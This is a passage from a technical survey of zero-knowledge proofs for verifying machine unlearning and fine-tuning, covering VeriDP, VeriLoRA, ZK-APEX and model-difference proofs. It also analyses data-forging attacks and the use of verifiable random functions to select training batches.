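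*VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model was trained with differential privacy. This is useful for unlearning because differential privacy uses noise to defend against attackers who compare a model before and after a deletion. A company might add less noise than it promised in order to keep its model more accurate. VeriDP therefore proves that at every training step the company limited the size of each record's gradient and added the right amount of noise, without revealing the noise.

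VeriDP also uses Merkle tree paths to prove that each record in a batch belongs to the committed dataset, and it carries the dataset commitment from one step to the next. An unlearning protocol needs the same link between the data and the training.

The largest model tested, on a single core of a laptop processor, was ResNet-18, with 11 million weights. Proofs were 3 to 4 kilobytes and took 2 to 5 milliseconds to check, and proving time grew in proportion to the number of records. The security level behind these figures is unclear because the paper states that the experiments used a 255-bit field, but also that the software uses a 61-bit field by default, which Abdolmaleki and colleagues warn may be too small for some applications.

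### Fine-tuning a language model with VeriLoRA

Companies rarely retrain a language model to delete a record, because of the cost. They usually fine-tune the existing model, which makes a proof of fine-tuning especially relevant. Liao, Wang and colleagues, in *VeriLoRA*, which they presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2026, describe the first such proof for large language models. They had posted an earlier version in 2025 under the name *zkLoRA*. (ZKLoRA, a different system from the same year, proves only that a company applied its fine-tuned weights correctly when answering a query.)

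A language model consists of a stack of layers, each with two parts. In the attention part, every token, or piece of a word, collects information from other tokens. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately. Attention multiplies its input by three matrices of weights to get the queries $Q$, the keys $K$ and the values $V$, and computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

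The softmax function turns the scores in each row into positive numbers that add up to 1. These numbers determine how much information each token takes from every other token, and $V$ contains that information.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights $W$ as they are and trains a correction made of two narrow matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains almost 17 million weights. With a rank of 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, so together they contain about 131,000 weights. VeriLoRA applies LoRA only to the matrix that produces the values $V$ in each layer and freezes everything else. In a model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers, a rank of 16 would leave about 4 million weights to train, or 0.06% of the total.

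Freezing the other weights saves less proving work than this percentage suggests. To compute the gradients for $B$ and $A$, the company still has to run the record through the whole model and propagate the gradient back through the frozen layers. It avoids only computing the gradients and updates of the frozen weights, which account for at most a third of the arithmetic in ordinary training.

For each mini-batch, VeriLoRA proves three phases:

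1. Forward pass: the company ran the record through every layer and computed the loss from the model's predictions.
2. Backward pass: it computed the gradient $G$ of the loss with respect to $W'$ in every layer.
3. Update: it changed the two small matrices by gradient descent.

$$B \leftarrow B - \eta\,G A^\top, \qquad A \leftarrow A - \eta\,B^\top G$$

Sumcheck covers the matrix products, and lookup tables cover most of the rest. Softmax takes extra work because it involves both exponentials and a division. VeriLoRA removes the division by subtracting a suitable number $s$ from all the scores in a row:

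$$\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} = e^{z_i - s}, \qquad s = \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The exponents cover too wide a range for a single lookup table, so the company splits each one into digits, looks up the exponential for each digit in a separate table, and multiplies the results. For example, 1000 has the digits 3 and 232 in base 256, so $e^{-1000} = e^{-3 \times 256} \times e^{-232}$. VeriLoRA uses five tables with 65,536 rows each, whereas a single table for all combinations would need $2^{80}$ rows.

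### What VeriLoRA measured

Liao and colleagues tested six models with between 3 and 13 billion weights on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Each mini-batch contained a single record from C4, a public collection of English web text. Proving one training step took between 122 seconds for LLaMA-3.2 3B and 249 seconds for OPT-13B. Verification took 1.9 to 3.7 seconds.

Committing to the weights took a further 156 seconds for the smallest model and 554 seconds for OPT-13B, and the commitments added between 136 and 233 megabytes. Since the frozen weights never change, the company should be able to reuse most of this work in later steps.

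A step on LLaMA-3.2 3B took 0.89 seconds without a proof, so the proving overhead was a factor of about 137, not counting the commitments. Liao and colleagues, however, describe it as roughly three orders of magnitude. They don't report the rank of the LoRA matrices or the length of the text, both of which affect the time.

VeriLoRA does not fold its proofs together. Proving that OPT-13B was fine-tuned on 1,000 records, one at a time, would take almost three days, and each verifier would need about an hour to check the proofs.

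The protocol as printed in the paper also has gaps that a dishonest company could exploit:

- The formula for matrix products adds up all the entries with equal weight, where zkDL uses a random point. It therefore compares only the totals. In the two-by-two example, swapping the 10 and the 7 in the top row of $Y$ would leave the total at 33 and pass the check.
- The conditions for softmax do not include a check that the results add up to 1. A company could choose a different $s$ and scale all the numbers in a row up or down.
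- Each layer adds its input to its output, so part of the gradient bypasses the feed-forward part. The printed gradient formula leaves this part out, and a proof based on it would certify the wrong update.

The code is public, so an auditor can check whether the implementation is stricter than the description. The three gaps show that what a valid proof guarantees depends on the exact equations in the circuit, though all three have known fixes.

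### From fine-tuning to unlearning

The changes a company would have to make to VeriLoRA depend on where the deleted record was. If the record was only in the fine-tuning data, the company can discard $B$ and $A$ and train new ones on the retained set. This is exact unlearning, because the frozen weights were never trained on the record. The loss function stays the same, and the company has to prove that it carried out an ordinary fine-tuning run.

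If the record was in the original model's training data, its influence is in the frozen weights. Exact unlearning would then require retraining the whole model, so companies use approximate methods that fine-tune the model with an unlearning objective, a loss function designed to make it forget the record.

The simplest such method is optimization-based unlearning, which runs gradient descent backwards on the forget set. In VeriLoRA's update formulas, the two minus signs become plus signs, and the rest of the proof stays the same. But raising the loss without limit can ruin a model, so many methods combine it with ordinary training on retained records:

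$$\mathcal{L}_{unlearn} = -\mathcal{L}(\text{forget set}) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(\text{retained set})$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Each step now needs at least two records, one from each set, so proving a step on LLaMA-3.2 3B would take about four minutes.

Other objectives compare the new model with the original. Negative preference optimization, for example, multiplies each backward step by

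$$\frac{2p^\beta}{p^\beta + p_0^\beta}$$

where $p$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities that the new and the original model give to the passage, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. This factor starts at 1 and approaches 0 as the model forgets the passage, which slows the unlearning down before it does too much damage. The company would have to prove a second forward pass through the original model, or prove it once per passage and commit to the result. The original model is simply $W$ without $BA$, so the existing commitments cover it. The circuit would also need logarithms, because the probability of a long passage is too small for fixed-point numbers.

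All of these objectives require a proof tied to specific data, which VeriLoRA does not provide. It commits to the weights but not to a training dataset, so a company could run gradient ascent on an unrelated text and present the proof to the owner of the record it was asked to delete. The circuit would have to check that the text's hash matches the hash of the record in the deletion request, and that the other texts belong to the retained set. It could do this with Merkle paths like those in VeriDP.

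VeriLoRA proves training with plain gradient descent, but most fine-tuning of language models uses optimizers such as AdamW, which adjust each weight's update according to earlier gradients. A proof of AdamW must track two extra numbers per trained weight from one step to the next and cover a square root and a division in each update. With LoRA, this extra work applies only to the small matrices.

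### Verifiable Fine-Tuning

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes another system with most of these features. It supports LoRA fine-tuning with AdamW, commits to the dataset, proves that each batch comes from it, and uses recursion. The paper reports that proving a step takes 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16, on a server with up to four graphics processors. The final proof is about 4 megabytes and takes less than 0.2 seconds to check.

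These figures are hard to accept as measurements of a working system. The paper names neither the language model nor the proof software. It gives the training set as 200,000 records and the batch size as 64, so one epoch should take about 3,100 steps, but its proofs for one epoch cover 10,000 steps. The limits on how many records of each type the company may use add up to 15,600 per epoch. That is far below the size of the training set, yet Akgül and colleagues report that no run exceeded the limits.

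The stated proof size is also inconsistent with the amount of computation. Akgül and colleagues put it at a few million constraints per step, but a batch of 64 texts with 2,048 tokens each contains 131,072 tokens, and even a model with a billion weights needs about a billion multiplications per token. Their formula counts the trained weights and the attention but has no term for multiplying by the frozen weights.

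Akgül and colleagues propose handling deletions by repeating the steps that used the record, this time without it, and issuing an updated proof. Each step depends on the earlier ones, so the company would have to repeat every step from the record's first appearance onwards. The paper describes this idea in one sentence and reports no test of it.

No published system appears to have proved unlearning by gradient ascent, or by any other fine-tuning objective, on a language model. *Verifiable Unlearning on Edge* (2025) calls such proofs impractical for phones and similar devices. Both that paper and *ZK-APEX* instead use approximate methods that take less computation to prove.

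In the newest work on language models, *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove how well the finished model performs on texts set by an auditor, because they consider a proof of the full training process too computationally demanding. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the operations they covered took 131 seconds, regardless of how long the company had trained it.

### The systems compared

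The systems differ in hardware, numerical precision and the parts of training they prove, so their times can be compared only by order of magnitude. The figures for VeriLoRA exclude the commitments to the weights.

| System | Model | Records per step | Hardware | Time to prove one step | Proof size | Time to verify | One proof for many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL (Sun and colleagues) | 8-layer network, 10 million weights | 64 | Graphics processor | Under 1 s | – | – | Yes, by stacking |
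| ZkAudit (*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*) | MobileNet v2 | 1 | Cloud machine | 47.5–328 s | – | 10 ms | No |
| Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | Reduced VGG-11, 10 million weights | 16 | – | 22 min | 1.36 MB | 103 ms | Yes, by recursion |
| SUMMER (Li and Fan) | Mini-Char-RNN, 12 million weights | – | – | 70.1 s | 165 KB | 20 ms | Yes, by recursion |
| VeriDP (Abdolmaleki and colleagues) | Up to ResNet-18, 11 million weights | Varies | One processor core | – | 3–4 KB | 2–5 ms | Yes, by recursion |
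| VeriLoRA (Liao and colleagues) | LLaMA-3.2 3B, LoRA only | 1 | One A100 | 122 s | – | 1.9 s | No |
| VeriLoRA (Liao and colleagues) | OPT-13B, LoRA only | 1 | One A100 | 249 s | – | 3.7 s | No |

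## Unlearning methods designed to be cheap to prove

All the systems in the table above prove training by repeating its arithmetic inside the proof. Even then, proving time depends on the unlearning method. In tests by Eisenhofer and colleagues, proving optimization-based unlearning took 53 seconds, while proving retraining took almost five minutes. A company can reduce proving time far more with a method whose result is easy to check, because it then doesn't have to prove how it found the result.

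### Checking a result instead of repeating the work

A prover can show that a list was sorted correctly by proving that the new list is in order and has the same entries as the old one, without proving each step of the sort. Similarly, computing 30/x directly in a 255-bit field takes more than 250 multiplications, but if the prover supplies the answer r, the circuit needs only one constraint, r · x = 30.

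*Efficient Representation of Numerical Optimization Problems for SNARKs* (Angel, Blumberg and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to optimization problems. An earlier compiler followed the solver's steps and needed over a million multiplications for a linear program with three variables and three equations. The paper's compiler, Otti, instead checks a certificate of optimality, which consists of extra values showing that no better solution exists. Its proofs took between 0.1 and 19 seconds. For linear programs, making a proof took 30 to 40 times as long as finding the solution.

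For simple models, the gradient can serve as the certificate. In the earlier example, the model predicts the same number for everyone. After B is deleted, full training on A, C and D gives their average, 4. The errors are 0, 2 and −2, which add up to 0, and this happens only at the lowest point of the loss. The old weight of 5.5 fails the check because its errors add up to 4.5. One pass over the retained set is therefore enough to prove the result of exact unlearning, however many steps the training took.

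Neural networks have no such certificate. Their loss has many points where the gradient is zero, and training usually stops before it reaches one. Otti covers only some problems solved with gradient descent, and uses certificates with a small chance of error. For a large network, the unlearning method itself has to produce something easy to check.

### Masking weights and adjusting the rest

*ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill, Davidson and Haddadi, MLSys 2026) describes such a method. A provider distributes a trained model, and each client, such as a phone owner, fine-tunes it on private data. Later the provider wants to remove some of its own training records, the forget set, from every copy. Neither side can retrain a personalized model alone, because the provider cannot see the clients' models and the clients have neither the forget set nor the retained set.

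The provider first picks weights to set to zero. If the loss on the forget set has gradient $g_i$ and curvature $c_i$ for the weight $\theta_i$, zeroing that weight changes the loss by about

$$-g_i\theta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}c_i\theta_i^2$$

The provider publishes a mask, which is a list of the weights with the highest scores. It computes the scores on the original model, so one mask serves all clients. The scores are less accurate for a client whose fine-tuning has changed the model a lot.

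Zeroing these weights also harms the model's accuracy on the client's own data, so the client adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. The adjustment comes from Optimal Brain Surgeon, a method from 1993 for shrinking networks. It uses a curvature matrix $C$, which describes how quickly the loss on the client's data rises as the weights move. The client looks for the change $\delta$ that zeroes the set $M$ of masked weights and raises this loss the least:

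$$\min_\delta\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top C\,\delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta_M = -\theta_M$$

If $E_M$ is the matrix that picks out the masked weights, the solution is

$$\delta = -C^{-1}E_M\,(E_M^\top C^{-1}E_M)^{-1}\,\theta_M$$

The circuit never evaluates this formula. It takes $\delta$ from the client, along with one extra number $\lambda$ for each masked weight, and checks three conditions:

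$$\theta_{new} = \theta + \delta, \qquad \delta_M + \theta_M = 0, \qquad C\delta + E_M\lambda = 0$$

The first condition connects the old and new weights, both of which must match their commitments. The second ensures that the masked weights are zero. The third ensures that no further adjustment of the other weights would lower the loss, as long as $C$ is positive definite, meaning that $\delta^\top C\delta$ is positive for every nonzero change $\delta$.

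These conditions contain only additions and multiplications, with no activation functions. They also avoid inverting $C$, which takes on the order of 134 million multiplications for a block of 512 weights, while multiplying $C$ by $\delta$ takes about 262,000. The client estimates $C$ beforehand from gradients on a sample of its data, for instance 1,000 records, and treats blocks of weights separately, ignoring interactions between them.

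### An example with two weights

Suppose a model predicts $\theta_1x_1 + \theta_2x_2$ with the weights 2 and 1. The client has two records, with features (1, 1) and (2, 1) and correct outputs 3 and 5, which the model predicts exactly. In a linear regression, the curvature matrix contains the averages of the products of the features:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -6 \\ -6 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

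The provider masks the first weight. If the client only zeroes it, the model predicts 1 for both records, and the loss (half the average squared error) rises from 0 to 5. The formula instead gives

$$\delta = -\frac{2}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ -6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -2 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new weights are 0 and 4, the model predicts 4 for both records, and the loss is only 0.5.

To check this, the circuit computes $C\delta = (-0.5,\ 0)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, both entries of the third condition are zero. If the client had left the second weight at 1, the second entry would have been −3 and the check would have failed.

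*Verifiable Unlearning on Edge*, a 2025 poster on an earlier version of the method, gives the formula for one masked weight at a time. That formula produces the same result here, but it is incorrect when the mask covers several weights that interact. If the provider masked both weights and the client added the two separate adjustments, the weights would end at 0.6 and 3 instead of zero. The newer formula solves for all the masked weights in a block together.

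### Results on images and program code

Maheri and colleagues tested the method on ViT-B/16, an image classifier with about 86 million weights. The provider's model was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photos, and the client fine-tuned it on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. The forget set was 33,600 randomly chosen photos, or 2.6% of the original training data. The mask zeroed 4% of the weights in the feed-forward layers.

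The table compares the method with gradient ascent, retraining and SCRUB, which alternates between raising the loss on the forget set and lowering it on retained data. The membership attack is meant to distinguish photos in the forget set from unseen ones, and a score of 50% is equivalent to guessing.

| Method | Accuracy on forget set | Accuracy on client's data | Membership attack | Time to prove |
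|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 89.5% | 81.0% | 54.0% | – |
| Mask only | 50.2% | 74.3% | 50.4% | 1.5 hours |
| Mask and adjustment (ZK-APEX) | 50.2% | 80.9% | 50.2% | 2 hours |
| Gradient ascent, one epoch | 50.2% | 72.6% | 50.3% | 4.9 million hours (estimate) |
| SCRUB, one epoch | 53.3% | 79.6% | 50.6% | 9.7 million hours (estimate) |
| Retraining | 50.1% | 81.0% | 50.0% | 25 million hours (estimate) |

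Making the proof took at most 0.7 GB of memory. The proof was 401.5 MB and took 10 minutes to check.

The adjustment clearly works for the client, who regains almost all the accuracy that masking removed. The evidence of forgetting is weaker, because the attack scored only 54% even before unlearning, compared with 50.2% after.

The low accuracy on the forget set is also puzzling. The attack score of 54% suggests that the original model recognized at least 80% of unseen photos. If it had recognized only half, an attack that merely checked whether its answer was right would have scored about 70%. A retrained model is not trained on the forget set, so it should also recognize about 80% of those photos, but the one tested recognized only 50.1%. It may simply be a weaker model, in which case masking may have matched it by damaging photo recognition in general. Accuracy on the retained photos would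 help settle this, but *ZK-APEX* does not report it.

Other tests on the same classifier gave similar results. When the client trained only small added layers instead of the whole model, accuracy on its data was 82.5% before unlearning, 77.9% after masking and 81.4% after the adjustment. With forget sets of up to 10% of the training data, accuracy on the forget set stayed close to that of a retrained model. At 20% the model forgot noticeably less, probably because the mask stayed the same size.

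The second model was OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million weights. Maheri and colleagues fine-tuned it on code in Scala, C, C++ and Java, then personalized it on Rust. The forget set was 4.8% of the Scala examples.

| Method | Accuracy on forget set | Accuracy on Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 65.3% | 77.4% |
| Mask only | 61.9% | 71.6% |
| Mask and adjustment | 61.8% | 75.6% |
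| Retraining | 61.5% | 77.3% |

The adjustment recovered about 70% of the lost accuracy on Rust, a smaller share than for images. The paper and its appendices give no proving time, proof size or memory use for this model, so the reported proof measurements apply only to the image classifier.

The earlier poster doesn't report proving time, verification time or proof size. Its forget set was all the bird photos, and after unlearning the model still classified 59.5% of birds correctly, down from 93.7%. A model trained without bird photos would be very unlikely to reach that accuracy.

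### The claimed speedup and the size of the proof

*ZK-APEX* reports that its proofs are more than ten million times faster to generate than proofs of retraining. This compares a measured two hours with an estimated 25 million hours. The gradient circuits for the other methods did not fit into 256 GB of memory, so Maheri and colleagues split them into smaller circuits, measured those, and multiplied the results by the number of circuits and records.

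The estimate for retraining is probably much too low. If one epoch of gradient ascent covers all 33,600 photos in the forget set, each photo takes about 146 hours to prove. At that rate, the 25 million hours estimated for retraining would cover about 171,000 photos, but a single epoch on the retained set has about 1.26 million. The verification times are also inconsistent, because the retraining proof would be five times as large as the one for gradient ascent but take more than 18,000 times as long to check.

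However, specialized systems are far faster than the circuits behind these estimates. VeriLoRA proved a fine-tuning step on one record in 122 seconds, for a language model more than 30 times the size of the classifier. At that speed, proving an epoch of gradient ascent on the forget set would take about 47 days. The times are only roughly comparable, since VeriLoRA used a graphics processor and trained only a small part of the model. But they suggest that the advantage over gradient ascent is a factor of hundreds rather than millions, which would still save a lot of proving time.

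At 401.5 MB, the proof is also large for a SNARK. It is larger than the classifier, which takes up about 346 MB at four bytes per weight. The proof is still much smaller than the whole witness, because with blocks of 256 weights the curvature matrix has 256 entries for every weight. But the client proves each block separately, so the total proof size grows in proportion to the model. Recursion could merge the block proofs into one short proof, but this would require more proving.

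These demands are tolerable for a single client. *ZK-APEX* estimates that the upload takes two to three minutes on an ordinary connection, and one proof covers a whole batch of deletion requests. But every client has to send its own proof, so a million clients would send about 400 terabytes of proofs for each batch. Checking them would take about 19 years of computing time, which the provider would have to spread over many machines.

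Maheri and colleagues also ran the prover on an iPhone, one block at a time, and estimate that proving the complete model would take a few hours. Memory could become a problem with larger masks. For blocks of 512 weights, masking 8% of the weights instead of 2% made proving take 3.6 times as long and use eight times as much memory.

### A curvature matrix without data

The client commits to its curvature matrix, but the circuit doesn't verify that the matrix came from real data. It also doesn't check that the matrix is positive definite, which the proof of optimality requires.

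A dishonest client can exploit this by committing to a matrix of zeros. Then $C\delta$ is always zero, so with $\lambda = 0$ the third condition holds for any change. In the example with two weights, the client still has to set the first weight to 0, but it can set the second to any value.

A check for positive definiteness would rule out the matrix of zeros but not every false matrix. Suppose the client wants to raise the second weight by 10 and already knows the mask. It can commit to

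$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 26 & 5 \\ 5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is positive definite. For $\delta = (-2, 10)$, the second entry of $C\delta$ is $5 \times (-2) + 1 \times 10 = 0$, as required. The client therefore also has to commit to the matrix before the provider publishes the mask. In the printed protocol the client does this, but a provider would have to enforce the same order whenever the client fine-tunes the model again and needs a new matrix.

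This freedom matters because a network can relearn with its other weights. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned image classifiers after unlearning, using only retained data. For many unlearning methods, accuracy on the forget set rose from around 50% to nearly 100%, while a retrained model stayed at 50%. A client could try similar fine-tuning while keeping the masked weights at zero, then use a false matrix to present the result as the prescribed adjustment.

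To link the matrix to data, the client would have to prove the gradients it used. Proving them for 1,000 records would take about 34 hours even at VeriLoRA's speed, compared with two hours for the current proof. The client would also need to commit to its data, and someone would have to decide which data counts as genuine.

### Who checks the mask

The provider chooses the mask, and *ZK-APEX* describes no proof that the mask fits the forget set. The method is meant for a provider that wants the records removed and distrusts its clients. But if a photographer demands the removal of copyrighted photos, the provider may prefer to keep its model as it is. It could mask weights already close to zero. Every client would still produce a valid proof, and the models would hardly change.

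To prove the mask without sorting the scores again, the provider could show that every masked weight scores at or above some threshold and every other weight at or below it. But it would also have to prove the scores, which require a gradient for every record in the forget set. That takes about as much computation as one epoch of gradient ascent, and the method was designed to avoid proving that kind of computation. The provider would need only one such proof per batch, however, because all the clients use the same mask.

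A client could secretly keep its old model, as the dishonest server does in Balbás, Fiore and colleagues (2026). *ZK-APEX* does not cover the deletion of old weights. It does require all later answers to come from the committed new model, but enforcing this would take proofs of inference.

### Proofs that limit how far a model moved

Model-difference proofs leave out even more of the computation. They show that the difference between two committed models stays within an agreed limit, without covering how anyone produced the new model. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, give proofs for three kinds of limit:

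- on rank, as in LoRA;
- on the number of weights that changed;
- on the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of its squares.

To prove the rank of the update, the prover commits to LoRA's two narrow matrices as polynomials. The verifier then checks at a random point that their product equals the difference between the models. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 8, the proof was 2.2 kilobytes and took 28.6 seconds to make.

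Shang and colleagues also applied all three proofs to a LoRA-fine-tuned version of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. The combined proof was 1.7 MB and took about six minutes to make and 10.5 milliseconds to check. However, their prototype is written in Python and only simulates the polynomial commitments, so these times do not show how long a secure version would take.

The proof for the overall size has a more serious problem. The prover gives each weight's change a random plus or minus sign, adds up the signed changes, and proves that the total is below a threshold. With the 40 random totals in the experiments and an error rate of 0.5%, the formula sets the threshold at about 4.4 times the agreed limit. If only one weight changed, every total equals that change, apart from its sign. A single weight can therefore change by about 4.4 times the limit and always pass, although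 according to the theorem, the proof should catch anything above about 1.35 times the limit.

The error is in the security proof, which applies a bound on the chance of large totals as if it limited the chance of small ones. The experiment doesn't fit the formula either. This threshold should reject a change of 1.5 times the limit, spread evenly over the weights, about 13% of the time, but Shang and colleagues report 498 rejections in 500 trials.

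A model that has not changed at all satisfies even a sound upper limit on the change, so meeting the limit is not evidence of removal. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves for a class of small networks that returning the original model does not count as successful unlearning. *ZK-HybridFL* (2026) adds a lower limit in a system where many participants train a shared model and send in their updates. For a small image classifier, proving that an update lies between the two limits took about 26 seconds on an ordinary processor.

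A lower limit on the size of the change rules out doing nothing, but not a change in the wrong direction. In the first example with four records, deleting B should move the weight from 5 to 4. A proof that the weight moved by exactly 1 would also be valid if it moved to 6.

In large models, too, how far unlearning moves the weights is a poor guide to how much the model forgets. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) compared unlearning methods on LLaMA-3.2 3B, then fine-tuned the models again to see how much forgotten text came back. Selective pruning, a masking method that the 2025 poster builds on, moved the weights more than 100 times as far as negative preference optimization. Yet after the extra fine-tuning, its average score for reproducing the forgotten text was 0.39, compared with 0.19 for negative preference optimization and 0.08 for a model that had never seen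 the text. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (Cheng and Amiri, 2026) likewise finds that models joined by a path of low loss can differ substantially on privacy measures.

Limits on the change are more useful as an addition to a proof of unlearning. A limit on rank, for example, could assure a client that a provider's update did not rewrite the whole model. To learn about the deleted record, a verifier has to test something that depends on it. With the method of Liang and colleagues, an auditor can choose a single record after the company has committed to its model, and the company then proves the model's loss on that record. An unusually low loss is a sign that the model has memorized the record.

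## Why the order of training data must be fixed in advance

The same records can train different models, depending on the order in which the company uses them. In the example with one weight, training on A, B, C and D gave 5, and retraining on A, C and D gave 4. Other orders of those three records give other weights:

| Order | Final weight |
|---|---|
| C, A, D | 4.25 |
| A, C, D | 4 |
| C, D, A | 3.75 |
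| D, C, A | 3.25 |
| A, D, C | 3 |
| D, A, C | 2.75 |

All six are correct training runs on the retained set. If the agreed procedure draws records at random and allows repeats, the sequence A, D, D is also possible, and it moves the weight from 0 to 2, then 4, then 5. A company allowed to choose the order could therefore prove that it retrained without B and still end up with the same model it had before.

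Forging means presenting a training history that omits a particular record but yields the same or nearly the same weights as a history that includes it. The possibility of forging affects both how unlearning is defined and how proofs are designed.

### Unlearning as a procedure

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that nobody can define unlearning by looking at the weights. Their argument runs as follows:

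1. Approximate unlearning usually counts as successful if the new weights are close to weights that training without the record could have produced.
2. Different datasets can lead to nearly the same weights, even if only one of them contains the record.
3. The old weights may therefore already meet the definition, and the company could claim success without changing anything.
4. A training log doesn't solve this. Such a log lists the weights after each step and the batch that produced them. An auditor repeats the steps and accepts each one whose result is within a small tolerance. A log that leaves out the record can pass too, even if the company never retrained.
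5. Unlearning therefore has to mean running a procedure that removes the record's effect, and the company has to provide evidence that it ran this procedure.

Proof of learning is a method for showing who trained a model. It works against thieves because someone who steals a finished model has no training log and would have to invent a whole training run. But a company that wants to avoid unlearning a record already has the true log and needs to change only the steps that used that record.

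Thudi and colleagues suggest using verifiable computation to provide the evidence. Eisenhofer and colleagues cite this argument to explain why, instead of inspecting a company's model, they prove that the company executed an algorithm.

The second premise rests on how batches work. A training step uses the average update over a batch of $b$ records. If single updates have mean $\mu$ and total variance $\sigma^2$, the average $\bar g$ satisfies

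$$\Pr\big(\lVert \bar g - \mu \rVert \ge \varepsilon\big) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Two batches that are both within $\varepsilon$ of the mean are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, so large batches from the same source lead to nearly the same step. But the batches may have to be very large. With $\sigma = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the formula gives no useful bound for batches of up to 10,000 records, and the bound falls to 1% only at a million records.

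Thudi and colleagues assume that batch size can grow without limit and that the company can collect as many records as it likes. They prove that, for any tolerance above zero, some datasets produce logs that can be reproduced within that tolerance using a completely different dataset. This rules out a definition of unlearning that relies on logs alone, but it does not show that a company with a fixed dataset and ordinary batches can forge a particular log. In experiments on a small classifier of handwritten digits, they matched single steps with an error below $10^{-4}$, and about $10^{-6}$ for suitably large batches.

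### How close a match has to be

Auditors allow a tolerance because graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured this noise for several kinds of network, including transformers, on tables, images and text. Known forgeries often produced errors several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor who sets the tolerance at the noise level would catch them.

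An auditor may not need to tolerate any numerical differences between training runs. Srivastava and colleagues controlled the rounding so that three types of Nvidia graphics processor produced identical training runs for models of up to 117 million weights.

At zero tolerance, the evidence favours the auditor. Baluta, Nikolić and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, give conditions under which no other set of records could have produced a given step. Baluta compares such a step to a collision-resistant hash. According to Wang and colleagues, the test is whether a certain system of equations has a non-trivial solution. For two batches of the same size, the simplest version of such a system is

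$$\sum_i c_i\, g_i = 0$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of record $i$ at the current weights. The number $c_i$ is 1 if the record is only in the first batch, −1 if only in the second, and 0 otherwise. If the only solution is $c_i = 0$ for every record, the two batches must be the same.

The system has one equation per weight and one unknown per record. A model with one weight has a single equation, which is easy to satisfy. For example, if a fifth record E has a correct output of 8, the batches {B, C} and {A, E} both average 6 and move the weight equally. A network with 10 million weights and 50,000 training records has 200 times as many equations as unknowns, so a non-trivial solution would require an unusual coincidence, such as two records with identical gradients.

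*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* found that the conditions held at every checkpoint it sampled, including those the earlier method had classified as forgeable. The two findings are compatible because the earlier method accepted small errors. During further training, these errors grew until the final models clearly differed.

The result covers exact matches with other records from the dataset, but Suliman and colleagues also consider invented records. For fully connected networks, infinitely many batches may have the same gradient, but most contain impossible values, such as pixels outside the range 0 to 255. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding a valid batch may be computationally infeasible even for logistic regression.

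### Choosing batches in a valid proof

A SNARK works with whole numbers and a fixed rounding rule, so it leaves no margin for hardware noise. A company therefore cannot use one to prove that its old weights came from a batch that would produce only approximately the same weights. An audit of a training log is less strict because it has to allow for that noise.

But the company did retrain on A, D and D, and it proved the result without falsifying any step. With a larger model, it would not need to match the old weights exactly, since the proof covers whatever weights the training produces, and weights close to the old ones could preserve much of what the model had learned from B. The impossibility results for exact forgery therefore don't rule out this kind of cheating.

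The run A, D, D is legitimate if the order was random. It is a problem if the company chose that order because it leads back to the old weight, which depends on B. B then influences the new model through the choice of order, even though no batch contains B. Checking the arithmetic of each step cannot reveal this.

It is unclear how much influence a company could preserve this way in a large network. Wang and colleagues propose defences but do not test them against an attack. Small errors grow over time, which suggests that staying close to the old weights for thousands of steps is harder than matching a single step. However, the company also gets a new choice at every step.

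### Batches from a verifiable random function

To remove this choice, Wang and colleagues use a verifiable random function (VRF). The company has a secret key and publishes a matching public key. For any input string, the company can use the secret key to compute a number $r$ that looks random to everyone else, along with a proof that $r$ is the right number for that input. Anyone can check the proof with the public key.

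The company uses these numbers to pick the records for each batch and draws again if it gets a duplicate. The printed formula for a dataset of $N$ records, $r \bmod (N-1)$, has only $N-1$ possible results, so one record can never be picked. Using $r \bmod N$ fixes this.

The security argument counts the batches available to a dishonest company. Suppose a dataset has 1,024 records, one of which the company has to remove, and each batch holds ten. A company that chooses freely has $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ possible batches, while the VRF gives it 103 per epoch. If a random batch has probability $p$ of imitating one with the removed record, then the chance of at least one match among $k$ batches is

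$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Wang and colleagues conclude that random batches make a match far less likely, but the size of the effect depends on $p$:

| $p$ | Chance with free choice | Chance with random batches |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-30}$ | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | $10^{-28}$ |
| $10^{-6}$ | Almost 1 | $10^{-4}$ |
| 0.05 | Almost 1 | 0.995 |

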